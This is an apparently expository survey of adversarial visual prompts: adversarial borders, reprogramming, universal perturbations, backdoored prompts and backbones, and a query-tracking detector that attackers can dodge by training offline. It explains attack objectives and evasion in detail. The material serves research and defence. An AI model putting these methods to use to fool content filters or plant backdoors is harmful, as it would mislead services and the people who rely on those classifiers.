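# Visual prompting attacks on pretrained vision models: transfer across datasets and proposed defences

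## What a visual prompt is and how it can be turned into an attack

A visual prompt is a learned pattern that makes a pretrained image model do a new task without changing the model's weights. The pattern can consist of pixels placed over or around the image, or of extra vectors fed into a transformer alongside it. Computer-vision researchers borrowed the idea from language models as a way to adapt large networks with little computation. Attackers can use it too, because a learned pattern can often steer a network towards wrong answers as well as right ones.

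Fine-tuning, the standard way to adapt a network, takes a model trained on a large collection such as ImageNet-1k, whose photographs fall into 1,000 classes, and continues training all of its weights on the new task. Every task then needs its own stored copy of the model, which for the vision transformer ViT-Huge means 632 million weights. Prompting keeps the pretrained model, called the backbone, frozen. All tasks share one copy of the backbone, and each task adds only a small pattern and a rule for reading the backbone's output. The backbone, pattern and rule together make up the prompted model.

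Two other kinds of input are also called prompts but have nothing else in common with these learned patterns. One is the written instructions that *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) planted in images to hijack chat models. The other is the points and boxes that a user gives a segmentation model to mark an object. *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classes these as fixed prompts, with nothing learned in them.

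### Pixel prompts

Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, learned one pattern per dataset and added it to every image in that dataset. Training works as usual, except that the optimiser updates only the pattern. The pattern is added to an image, the image passes through the frozen network, and the gradient of the error flows back through the network to the pattern. Using the trained pattern requires only the ability to alter the input images, not access to the network's internals, which also benefits an attacker. Bahng and colleagues gave the example of a pedestrian who wears a prompt that makes cars' vision systems more likely to notice them.

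They tried three shapes on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images: a patch at a random place, a patch at a fixed place, and a border. A border 30 pixels wide did best. Its size is worth working out. A border of width $p$ on an image of height $H$ and width $W$ has $2p(H+W-2p)$ pixels, so on a 224 by 224 image:

$$2 \times 30 \times (224 + 224 - 60) = 23{,}280 \text{ pixels}$$

The border contains 23,280 pixels with three colour values each, which gives 69,840 adjustable numbers. It covers 46% of the picture's 50,176 pixels.

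Bahng and colleagues stretched each image to the full 224 by 224 pixels and added the pattern on top of its outer strip. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unleashing the Power of Visual Prompting At the Pixel Level*, pointed out that this damages the picture (in their illustration, the border obscures a cat's ears). They instead shrank the image to 164 by 164 and put the prompt around it. In their ablation, shrinking the image from full size to 164 raised average accuracy over 12 datasets from 80.5% to 82.2%. Both designs recur in work on attacks, and they differ in whether the prompt overwrites part of the image.

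How much a pixel prompt improves accuracy depends heavily on the backbone. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, classifies a picture by comparing it with a written description of each class. Across 12 datasets, Bahng and colleagues' border raised CLIP's average accuracy from 54.2% to 78.2%, compared with 83.1% for a linear probe, which trains one linear layer on the backbone's features. The gains varied widely. Accuracy rose from 5.1% to 88.4% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but fell from 85.9% to 85.0% on a set of pet breeds. With ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the border averaged only 25.7%, compared with 72.5% for the linear probe. A ResNet-50 with a pixel prompt got 10.1% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, so an attack on it can lower accuracy by at most 10.1 percentage points.

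### Label mapping

A classifier trained on ImageNet can only output ImageNet classes. If the new task is telling flowers apart, a rule called the label mapping has to convert outputs such as "daisy" or "paper towel" into the names of flowers.

The simplest label mapping is arbitrary. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, early work matched the first ten ImageNet classes to the CIFAR-10 classes in order, then trained the prompt to make the backbone's predictions fit those matches. In *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting*, Chen, Yao and colleagues compared this random mapping with two that use the backbone's predictions. Frequency-based mapping runs the new images through the backbone before any prompt training and assigns each new class to the ImageNet class that the backbone predicts most often for it. Iterative mapping repeats that assignment after every round of prompt training,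 because the prompt changes what the backbone predicts. The iterative version tends to find pairs that look alike. For instance, it matched spear thistles to the ImageNet class "cardoon", a plant of similar colour and shape.

A small experiment by Bahng and colleagues shows how much the label mapping matters. They asked a ResNet-50 to separate dogs from cats. The prompted model scored 100% when the new "dog" class was assigned to an ImageNet dog and "cat" to a cat, but 62.5% when the two were swapped. Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Reprogram Once*, tabulated results for a ResNet-18 with a border prompt on 12 datasets. Average accuracy was 27.2% with random mapping, 37.2% with frequency-based mapping and 40.6% with iterative mapping. Their own mapping, a linear rule fitted to all 1,000 output scores in one pass over the training data, reached 68.6% without any prompt training.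 On SVHN, the iterative mapping with a trained prompt did better (75.2% to 72.3%), but the averages suggest that much of the good or bad performance older papers attributed to the prompt was due to the mapping.

CLIP needs no such mapping, because the written descriptions of the new classes do the same job. An attacker who has the backbone but not the mapping can still try to cause errors, but will find it harder to choose which of the new classes the model predicts.

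### Token prompts

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, or token. Jia, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Prompt Tuning*, left the pixels untouched and inserted extra learned tokens into this sequence. In the shallow variant the tokens enter at the first layer only and travel through the network with the rest. Writing $x_0$ for the classification token whose final state gives the prediction, $E_0$ for the patch tokens and $P$ for the prompt, the first layer $L_1$ computes

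$$[x_1, Z_1, E_1] = L_1([x_0, P, E_0])$$

where $Z_1$ is what the layer makes of the prompt tokens. In the deep variant every layer receives a fresh set of learned tokens and discards the outputs of the previous set.

These prompts are small relative to the model. ViT-Base has 86 million weights and uses tokens of 768 numbers, so 50 shallow tokens contain 38,400 values, or 0.04% of the model. That is fewer values than the 30-pixel border has. The deep variant, with 50 tokens at each of the 12 layers, has about 460,000 values, or 0.53% of the model. Jia and colleagues replaced the label mapping with a linear layer that they trained along with the tokens, and the deep variant beat full fine-tuning on 20 of 24 tasks.

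For security, the main difference between the two kinds of prompt is who can apply them. Anyone who can alter an image can apply a pixel prompt, but a token prompt goes inside the model, so an attack through the tokens has to come from someone who supplies or edits part of the deployed system. According to Xiao and colleagues, authors often use "visual prompting" and "visual prompt tuning" interchangeably, although the first properly refers to pixels and the second to tokens.

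### The same objective with the sign changed

Let $f_\theta$ be the frozen backbone, $m$ the label mapping, $\delta$ the pattern and $\ell$ the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. In substance, Chen and colleagues write prompting as

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \ell\big(m(f_\theta(x+\delta)),\, y\big)$$

The goal is to find the one pattern that gives the lowest average loss over images $x$ with correct labels $y$, while keeping the weights $\theta$ fixed. For a token prompt, $P$ replaces $\delta$, and the trained linear layer replaces $m$.

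Replace "min" with "max" and the result is an attack:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \ell\big(m(f_\theta(x+\delta)),\, y\big)$$

The attack uses the same data, network and gradients as honest prompting, but the optimiser maximises the loss instead of minimising it. The set $\Delta$ contains the patterns that the attacker may use, for instance only those that fit in a border. Honest prompting can work without this limit, but an attack is only meaningful with one, because an unrestricted attacker could paint over the picture. To get one particular wrong answer $t$, the attacker keeps the "min" and replaces $y$ with $t$.

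Wu and colleagues call visual prompting the inverse process of an adversarial attack. The attack they describe computes a separate perturbation for each image, whereas the literal reverse of a prompt is a universal perturbation, a single pattern that makes the model fail on most images. Image-specific perturbations are at least as strong under the same limit because the attacker can fit them to each image, but this requires a new computation every time. Wu and colleagues also borrow two techniques from attack research, varied inputs and normalised gradients, to train better prompts.

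Adversarial reprogramming, an attack that makes a classifier perform a task of the attacker's choosing, came before visual prompting. Bahng and colleagues note in their change log that the first version of their paper overlooked this attack, and that their method is essentially the same for vision models. In their discussion, they include "improving or decreasing accuracy" as one of several design choices.

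In its plain sense, an adversarial visual prompt is a prompt optimised to cause errors in the frozen model. Some papers instead use the phrase for a prompt trained to defend the model, so it helps to check which purpose the prompt was optimised for.

### Four threat models

A threat model is a description of who the attacker is and what they control. Research on visual prompts uses four threat models, and results under one are weak evidence about the others.

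The most direct attack is a harmful prompt. The attacker either supplies the prompt or can get a pattern onto the inputs, and controls only that pattern, so the weights and label mapping are unchanged. The attacker computes the pattern using gradients, which anyone can get from a public backbone. A victim who tests a supplied prompt on a few labelled images will see accuracy collapse, so this attack suits someone who can alter the input stream better than someone who distributes prompts.

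A backdoored prompt gets around that check because it works normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. The model then gives the answer the attacker wants. The attacker is the prompt's supplier. *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023) describes a market in which non-experts obtain ready-made prompts as a service, and its attack, BadVisualPrompt, plants the backdoor in a pixel prompt. The supplier controls how the prompt is made but doesn't change the backbone's weights, so inspecting them would reveal nothing wrong. For the attack to work, someone must later put the trigger into an image.

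In *BadBone* (2026), the attacker is a malicious model provider who controls the weights and backdoors the backbone. The victim downloads the model and learns a prompt honestly. The stated aim is a backdoor that acts only when both a learned prompt and the trigger are present, so the provider has to design it for a prompt the victim has not yet learned.

Finally, the attacker may leave every component intact and only add a perturbation to the inputs of a finished prompted model. Such attackers vary greatly in how much they know about the model. In the white-box case, the attacker has the backbone, the prompt and the mapping, and can compute exact gradients through all of them. A more realistic attacker may know only which public backbone the victim started from, and hope that a perturbation made on it still works once the prompt is in place.

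### Budgets and projected gradient descent

Perturbations spread over the whole image are usually limited in how much they can change each value. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 4/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm means that no colour value may change by more than 4 of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image, or about 1.6% of the range. All 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image may change by that much at once. A border prompt is limited instead in how many values it can change, which is fewer than half of them, but it can change those by any amount. Accuracy figures under these two limits are not directly comparable, because a border prompt is plainly visible while a 4/255 perturbation is nearly invisible.

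Formally, as Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, put it, an adversarial example for a correctly classified image is a valid image within distance $\epsilon$ of the original that gets a different class. The standard tool for finding one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack. One step reads

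$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)$$

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the pixels, keeps only the signs, and moves every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value outside the allowed set $S$ back to its edge. The loss usually levels off after some tens of steps. To make a universal perturbation, the attacker can average the gradient over many images and update one shared pattern.

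Mądry and colleagues used adversarial perturbations to build a defence. Adversarial training seeks a perturbation that maximises the loss on each training image, then adjusts the network's weights to minimise the loss on the perturbed images. Their best CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. With a frozen backbone, the defender can change only the prompt and perhaps the output layer, so the minimisation is over tens of thousands of values instead of millions.

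### What the percentages count

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a specified attack. Robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robustness, because another attack might succeed on images where this one failed.

The definition of attack success rate is less settled. Suppose a prompted model classifies 600 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack leaves only 300 of those 600 correct. Robust accuracy is 30%. Attack success rate is 50% if a paper counts only the images that were correct before the attack, but 70% if it counts every wrong answer across all 1,000. Backdoor papers instead report the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. With ten equally common classes, a tenth of the test images already belong to the target class, so including them inflates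 the success rate. A model that always predicts the target class would score 100%, so a backdoor result means little without the model's clean accuracy.

### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses were very similar, which they took as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Croce and Hein found conditions where PGD fails. It uses a fixed step size, and a bad choice weakens the attack. Its usual loss, cross-entropy, also has a gradient that vanishes when the model is very confident. On one published CIFAR-10 defence, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel and PGD failed. Dividing the model's output scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, was enough to make the attack work.

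AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks with nothing to tune. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, is also a white-box method. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and queries the model up to 5,000 times per image. On more than 50 models from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

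Some PGD figures in the prompting literature are still useful. On the models trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness, the best ordinary PGD setting with cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, compared with 54.00% for the improved version. The problem is with individual defences that happen to hide their gradients, and PGD results alone are not enough to identify those defences.

Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test. An adaptive attack is stricter. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack constructed after the defence is fully specified, by an adversary who uses knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the threat model. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose papers had attempted adaptive evaluations. They concluded that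 adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen. An adaptive attack on a prompted model should at least take gradients through the whole chain of prompt, backbone and mapping, since a perturbation computed on the backbone alone is a weaker test.

### Three meanings of cross-dataset transfer

"Transfers across datasets" can describe three different experiments.

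In one kind of transfer, the attacker computes a perturbation on the images of dataset A and adds it to the images of dataset B without recomputing it. The backbone usually stays the same, but the prompt and the label mapping may both change with the task, and a perturbation that pushed images towards a class of A may have no corresponding class in B. So this kind of transfer seems more likely for attacks that only cause errors than for attacks with a chosen target.

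Another experiment concerns a provider who poisons a backbone without having the victim's training images and must prepare the attack on a substitute set. The attack transfers if it still works after the victim has learned a prompt on different data. The victim's prompt is new, and the trigger may be the only thing that carries over unchanged.

In the last kind of transfer, the defender trains a robust prompt or backbone on one dataset and measures robust accuracy on others. The defence succeeds only if clean accuracy transfers too, and low robust accuracy on the new data may only mean that the model was already poor at the new task.

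All three differ from what the older literature calls a transfer attack, where the attacker lacks direct access to the target network and crafts the perturbation on another one. The data and the network can also change together, in which case it is unclear which change caused a failure.

Benign prompts give a first hint of how well a shared pattern transfers to new images. Bahng and colleagues trained prompts for CLIP on tissue images from some hospitals and tested them on images from others, where the prompted model scored 89.8% and a linear probe 84.9%. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, the prompted model did worse than the linear probe, scoring 51.7% to the probe's 66.7%. In both tests the task stayed the same and only the source of the images changed, which is a milder shift than moving an attack from satellite pictures to house numbers.

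## A single border that misleads or reprograms a classifier

Two studies from 2018 showed that an attacker who cannot change a classifier's weights can still mislead or repurpose it by placing one fixed pattern around its input images. In the first, a border a few pixels wide made the classifier misclassify almost every image. In the second, a much larger border made it perform a different task. Both studies optimised a single pattern over many images through a frozen network, as visual prompting later did.

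### Adversarial framing

In *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*, Żołna, Zając and colleagues (2018) put a thin learned border around each image without changing the picture itself. The two-page conference version, which has the same title (Zając, Żołna and colleagues, 2019), gives the example of an uploader who wants to get violent or pornographic videos past a website's filter without spoiling them for viewers.

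The attacker needs the classifier's weights. Training starts from a random border $\theta$, surrounds every training image $x_i$ with it to give $\hat{x}_i$, and adjusts the border to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_i \log f_{y_i}(\hat{x}_i)$$

where $f_{y_i}$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The border improves as that probability approaches zero. Border values can lie anywhere between black and full brightness. On a 224 by 224 image, a border of width 1 adds 900 pixels and one of width 4 adds 3,648, compared with 23,280 in the 30-pixel border that Bahng and colleagues used as a prompt.

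The targets were a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with a clean accuracy of 76.13%, and a video network trained on UCF101, a set of clips showing people performing 101 kinds of action, with a clean accuracy of 85.95%. For comparison, Żołna and colleagues also tried borders of random noise and plain black ones. Accuracy at each width was as follows:

| Dataset and border | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
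|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, learned | 10.53% | 0.44% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| ImageNet, noise | 70.13% | 67.63% | 68.36% | 67.25% |
| ImageNet, black | 72.99% | 72.90% | 72.39% | 72.34% |
| UCF101, learned | 65.77% | 22.12% | 9.45% | 2.05% |
| UCF101, noise | 82.57% | 80.53% | 81.11% | 79.74% |
| UCF101, black | 84.94% | 84.73% | 84.75% | 84.59% |

An unlearned border lowers accuracy by at most 9 points, so nearly all of the damage comes from optimising the border. The video network was more resistant, even though its borders were thicker relative to its frames. Those frames are only 112 pixels wide, so a one-pixel border takes up 3.5% of the framed picture, the same share as a two-pixel border on ImageNet. With these borders, accuracy was 65.77% for the video network and 0.44% on ImageNet.

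Adding a border enlarges the image, which some networks can't accept, so Żołna and colleagues tried three ways to keep the size fixed. At width 1, accuracy was 33.87% when they shrank the picture to make room for the border and 43.78% when they painted the border over the picture's edge. It was 56.12% when they shrank the picture and border together, because resizing blends the border with neighbouring pixels. At width 4, accuracy was below 1.2% with all three methods.

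ResNet-50 classified most of the framed images as "maypole", and usually did so again with a newly trained border. Żołna and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that maypoles are so colourful that a bright border can easily resemble one. Heatmaps of the evidence behind each prediction show that the network relied on the edges of framed images instead of the object in the middle. The attack doesn't depend on an easy class, though. When they aimed width-4 borders at eight randomly chosen ImageNet classes, an average of 99.66% of images were classified as the chosen class, and the lowest rate for any of the eight was 99.15%.

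### A linear classifier with numbers

A linear classifier shows how one border can override thousands of different pictures. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, so the score of class $c$ splits into a part for the picture $x$ and a part for the border $b$:

$$s_c = w_c \cdot x + v_c \cdot b$$

The second part doesn't depend on the picture. A fixed border therefore adds the same amount to a given class's score for every image.

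A width-1 border has 900 pixels, or 2,700 colour values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose the maypole class has a weight of +0.002 on half of these values and −0.002 on the other half. The attacker sets the first half to 1 and the second half to 0, which adds 1,350 × 0.002 = 2.7 to the maypole score. Suppose the cat and dog classes have a weight of −0.001 on the values set to 1, so each of their scores falls by 1.35. A width-2 border has 5,424 values, so with the same weights it adds 5.42 to the maypole score and subtracts 2.71 from each of the others. The table gives the scores for cat, dog and maypole in that order, followed by the winner.

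| Picture | No border | Width 1 | Width 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 6, 1, 0: cat | 4.65, −0.35, 2.70: cat | 3.29, −1.71, 5.42: maypole |
| Blurry cat | 4, 1, 0: cat | 2.65, −0.35, 2.70: maypole | 1.29, −1.71, 5.42: maypole |
| Dog | 1, 3, 0.5: dog | −0.35, 1.65, 3.20: maypole | −1.71, 0.29, 5.92: maypole |

The width-1 border raises the maypole score by 4.05 relative to the competing classes. The clear cat image is still classified as a cat because the cat score led by 6, but doubling the border's width doubles the shift to 8.1, which is enough to change that prediction too. The attack works by adding up thousands of tiny weights.

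This also suggests why the classifier assigns nearly all framed images to one class. Since the shift is the same for every image, the simplest way to make them all wrong is to raise one class's score above the rest. Only images that belong to that class are then classified correctly. With 1,000 equally common classes, those are 0.1% of the images, which matches ResNet-50's accuracy with a border of width 4.

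In the linear case, the shift depends on the weights and the border but not on the dataset, which is a reason to expect a border to work on new images fed to the same network. The framing results agree with this for new images from the same dataset, since Żołna and colleagues trained each border on training images and measured accuracy on separate validation images. They did not test a border on a different dataset.

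### XSPA: thin lines on CLIP

*XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026) restricts an attack on CLIP to two thin diagonal lines that cross in an X and cover about 1.76% of a 224 by 224 pixel image. The optimiser lowers the correct class's score or raises that of a chosen wrong class. It also moves CLIP's representation of the image towards false descriptions and away from true ones. Penalties on large values and on abrupt changes along the lines keep the pattern smooth.

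Hu and colleagues tested the border on 300 COCO photographs of everyday scenes, with 80 possible classes. CLIP classified them zero-shot, without training on the task. Accuracy fell from 97% to 30% on OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and from 93% to 40.67% on OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. Two other CLIP-style encoders fell from 98% to about 60%. The 70% attack success rate they report for OpenCLIP counts every wrong answer, including the 3% that were wrong before the attack.

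XSPA fixes only the position of its lines and computes new pixel values for every image over 200 steps, whereas the border attack uses a single pattern for all images. A width-1 frame also takes up 1.76% of the framed picture, and it cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 76% to 11%. The two attacks' results are only loosely comparable, because the frame's colours were unrestricted and ImageNet has far more classes to confuse.

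Restricting the attack to an X shape makes it less effective. Hu and colleagues compared two attacks that could each change 1,532 pixels of a 384 by 384 image (1.04%), by up to a quarter of the full range per pixel. The attack that chose the pixels with the largest gradients produced the intended wrong class on 94.4% of images, compared with 83.4% for the X. Hu and colleagues therefore present the X as a stress test and do not claim it is the strongest attack.

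They also passed the altered images to models that write captions or answer questions. The scores GPT-4 assigned fell for all six models, but steering the output toward a chosen answer was much harder. Of 214 suitable images, 177 made CLIP choose the attacker's class, while none made the captioning model BLIP-2 mention it.

### Adversarial reprogramming

*Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) describes an attack meant to make a classifier correctly perform a task that the attacker picks. One example in the paper is that a spammer could get a photo service's classifier to solve CAPTCHAs, so that the service pays for the computation.

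They placed a small image $\tilde{x}$ in the middle of a large one and filled the rest with a learned pattern, the adversarial program. A fixed mapping $h$ assigned ImageNet labels to the new answers. For counting squares, "white shark" meant three and "ostrich" meant ten. With $X$ for the combined image and $W$ for the program's parameters, training solves

$$\min_{W}\; -\log P\big(h(y)\mid X\big) + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2$$

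The first term rewards the label that stands for the right answer, and the second limits overfitting. The counting images were 36 pixels wide inside a 299 by 299 frame, so the program surrounding them filled more than 98% of the picture.

Elsayed and colleagues trained a separate program for each network and task. The table gives test accuracy on counting, MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The last column gives MNIST accuracy for the same architectures with random, untrained weights.

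| Network | Counting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | MNIST, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.9% | 97.5% | 69.1% | 45.4% |
| Inception V4 | 100.0% | 96.5% | 66.8% | 18.6% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.9% | 97.4% | 67.2% | 11.4% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 62.1% | 10.3% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.4% | 96.6% | 63.0% | 17.6% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.7% | 95.0% | 58.6% | 93.3% |

The new task need not resemble the old one. When Elsayed and colleagues scrambled the digits' pixels to remove any resemblance to a photograph, all six networks still classified them with about 97% accuracy. Reprogramming also worked, with lower accuracy, when they shrank the program, made it faint, or hid the program and digits together inside an ordinary photograph.

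Adversarial training did little to prevent reprogramming. An adversarially trained Inception V3 reached 97.52% accuracy on MNIST when reprogrammed, compared with 97.53% for the ordinary model. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that such training covers small changes to photographs, whereas a program is a large change and the digits come from another dataset. The test involved only one network and one task, but it is early evidence that robustness to one kind of perturbation may not extend to another.

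### Where the linear account fails

A border can mislead the toy classifier above but cannot reprogram it. Adding the same border to two pictures changes their scores for a class by the same amount, so a picture that scored two points higher than the other still does. Elsayed and colleagues make the general point that in a linear model the program (here, the border) can only shift the biases and leaves the weights applied to the picture unchanged. Reprogramming therefore requires a model in which the program and the picture interact.

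Deep networks allow this through units such as the ReLU, which passes on a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. Suppose a unit receives 2 from one picture and 3 from another, and the border contributes −5. The totals become −3 and −2, which still differ by one, but the ReLU outputs zero for both, so whatever the unit detected no longer affects the answer. An attacker can change what the network computes by choosing which units to silence. Because of these units, the effect of a border in a deep network also varies with the picture, and the constant shift is only an approximation.

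In *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, Englert and Lazić (2022) prove that reprogramming can work on two-layer ReLU networks with random weights. They sort the units into those that help with the new task and those that hinder it. Their program adds nothing to the helpful units and a large negative number to the rest. For simple two-class data, and networks no wider than their input dimension, accuracy can come arbitrarily close to 100% as the input dimension grows. Their program covers the whole input, which gives it more freedom than a border.

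Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, tested how far a linear approximation goes in real networks. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss for image $i$ and $g$ is the average over all images, a program $\delta$ changes the loss by roughly $\delta \cdot g$. With values limited to the range from −1 to 1, the best choice is $-\mathrm{sgn}(g)$, which lowers the loss by $\lVert g\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values in $g$. One pattern can therefore serve many images if their gradients agree. They measured the agreement as

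$$r = \frac{\lVert g\rVert_1}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert g_i\rVert_1}$$

which is 0 when the gradients cancel out and 1 when none of them do.

Across 14 reprogramming tasks, $r$ correlated almost perfectly with accuracy (0.98) when measured after training the program, but had no significant correlation when measured before training, when a prediction would be useful. It was most misleading for two networks trained on handwritten Chinese digits and reprogrammed to read Arabic ones. Their initial $r$ was about 92%, far higher than in every other task, yet accuracy only reached about 20%. Englert and Lazić consider the correlation after training unsurprising and see no clear way to predict success from it. These failures also show that similarity between the original and new tasks doesn't reliably predict success, since ImageNet networks learned to read the Chinese digits with over 97% accuracy.

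Later work also casts doubt on the finding that untrained networks are hard to reprogram. Elsayed and colleagues took this finding as a sign that the original training matters, but acknowledged that badly scaled random weights might be the cause. Englert and Lazić found that random networks can be reprogrammed if their batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between layers, start with suitable values. With the right balance between image and program, all six of their architectures came close to the MNIST accuracies of the trained networks.

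### Detecting the attacker's queries

All of these attacks use gradients from a network whose weights the attacker has. An attacker who can only send images to an online service has to estimate the gradients from its outputs, which takes many queries. The attacker sends an image, sends it again with a small random change, and measures how the loss changes. Repeating this with $q$ different random changes and averaging the results gives a rough gradient for one image and takes $q+1$ nearly identical queries.

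In *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, the same group (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) used that repetition to catch the attacker. They adapted a detector that stores each user's past queries. An encoder network compresses every incoming image to 256 numbers, and the detector computes the image's average distance to the 50 most similar images in that user's history. If the average is below a threshold, the service blocks the account. They set the threshold so that ordinary ImageNet photographs, sent in random order, would trigger a false alarm 0.1% of the time.

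The attacks aimed to make AlexNet and ResNet-50 classify skin lesions or grade an eye disease. The detector needs 50 stored queries before it can check the next, so it can raise at most one alarm per 51 queries. It raised between 83% and 97% of the possible alarms. In one run, an attacker sent AlexNet 110,400 queries to obtain a program with 77.5% accuracy on the eye images and set off 1,810 alarms, or one blocked account for every 61 queries.

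An attacker can send fewer queries and trigger fewer alarms by training the program on a different network first and using the service only for the final adjustments. On the skin lesions, this cut the number of queries to AlexNet from 43,680 to 4,680 and the alarms from 805 to 78, while accuracy fell only from 79.4% to 78.7%. Detection rates in these runs were still between 68% and 89%, but the number of accounts the attacker needs is a better measure of how hard the attack is, and that fell by a factor of ten.

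Zheng and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker, who might space out or disguise the queries, and they assumed unlimited memory for storing past images. Their false-alarm rate may also be too low for customers who send consecutive video frames, which resemble each other much more than random photographs do. The detector responds to the search for a pattern, so it gives little protection when the service runs on a public backbone, because an attacker can download the weights and finish the border offline, without any trial queries.

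## Universal perturbations that lower accuracy across datasets

Żołna and colleagues tested their harmful borders only on new images from the dataset they had trained on. A short literature search found no study that trained an accuracy-lowering visual prompt on one dataset, added it to images from several others and counted the errors. *GhostPrompt* (2026) notes that research on attack transfer has mainly examined transfer to other models. Its adversarial prompts stay fixed across images, but they consist of text.

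The closest evidence comes from studies of universal perturbations, which spread one faint pattern over the whole image. They resemble pixel prompts, which *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* also describes as additive perturbations. Two studies tested such patterns on many datasets. One attacked models fine-tuned from a backbone that the attacker also had, and the other attacked models that used CLIP encoders the attacker had never seen. Neither study attacked a model with a learned visual prompt.

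### The original method

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced universal adversarial perturbations in 2017. Their algorithm builds a single shared pattern $\delta$ by going through a dataset one image at a time. For each image $x$, it finds the smallest extra change that pushes $x+\delta$ over the classifier's decision boundary, then adds that change to $\delta$. The finished pattern fools the classifier on most images from the dataset.

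Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, tested how well this method transfers across datasets. They built a pattern on ImageNet for a ResNet-101, and it caused errors on 88% of ImageNet images. The pattern was much less effective on ten other datasets, each with its own model fine-tuned from the same ResNet-101, where it raised the average error rate from about 13% to 44%.

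### Pre-trained adversarial perturbations

Ban and Dong wanted a pattern that would survive fine-tuning. Their attacker downloads a public backbone and has the ImageNet images used to train it, but knows nothing about the victims' tasks. When they compared weights before and after fine-tuning, they found that the upper layers change more than the lower ones. Lower layers detect edges and textures, which appear in every kind of photograph, so Ban and Dong aimed the attack there. Their low-level layer lifting attack (L4A) solves

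$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_p}\, \lVert f^{k}_{\theta}(x+\delta)\rVert_F^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le 0.05$$

where $D_p$ is the pretraining dataset and $f^k_\theta$ is the output of layer $k$, by default the first. The squared norm is the sum of the squares of all the layer's outputs, so the attack makes the layer respond as strongly as possible to everything. These responses drown out useful features, such as the tyres and lamps that a car classifier looks for. The loss needs no labels and no final prediction. A second version adds the same term for layer 2.

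Datasets also differ in brightness and contrast, and a pattern can overfit to ImageNet's. Ban and Dong therefore also made the pattern raise the layer's output on images of pure random noise. The noise has a different mean and spread each time, with the mean between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a ResNet-50, this raised the average error rate from 71.2% to 77.8%, while noise fixed to ImageNet's mean and spread lowered it from 71.2% to 69.5%.

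Ban and Dong's "attack success rate" is the error rate on the whole test set after the attack, including images that the model misclassified without it. The table gives averages over the ten datasets. SimCLRv2, MoCo and MAE are methods of pretraining a network without labels.

| Backbone | No attack | Original method | Best competitor | L4A with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, SimCLRv2 | 12.7% | 43.9% | 59.3% | 72.2% |
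| ResNet-50, SimCLRv2 | 13.6% | 55.2% | 69.3% | 77.8% |
| ViT-Base, MAE | 12.3% | 55.2% | 77.7% | 95.3% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo | not given | 54.3% | 54.3% | 59.7% |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | not given | 81.0% | 89.1% | 93.6% |

The loss of accuracy comes from the pattern's design, not its size. When Ban and Dong simply added 0.05 to the input images, the average error rate rose by about 0.2 points. By contrast, L4A reduced the vision transformer's accuracy to 4.7%, close to the average of about 3.9% expected from random guessing on these ten datasets.

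The figures somewhat overstate the effectiveness of all the attacks. Ban and Dong saved each pattern at four points during its optimisation and reported the best result, a choice that an attacker without the victim's data could not make.

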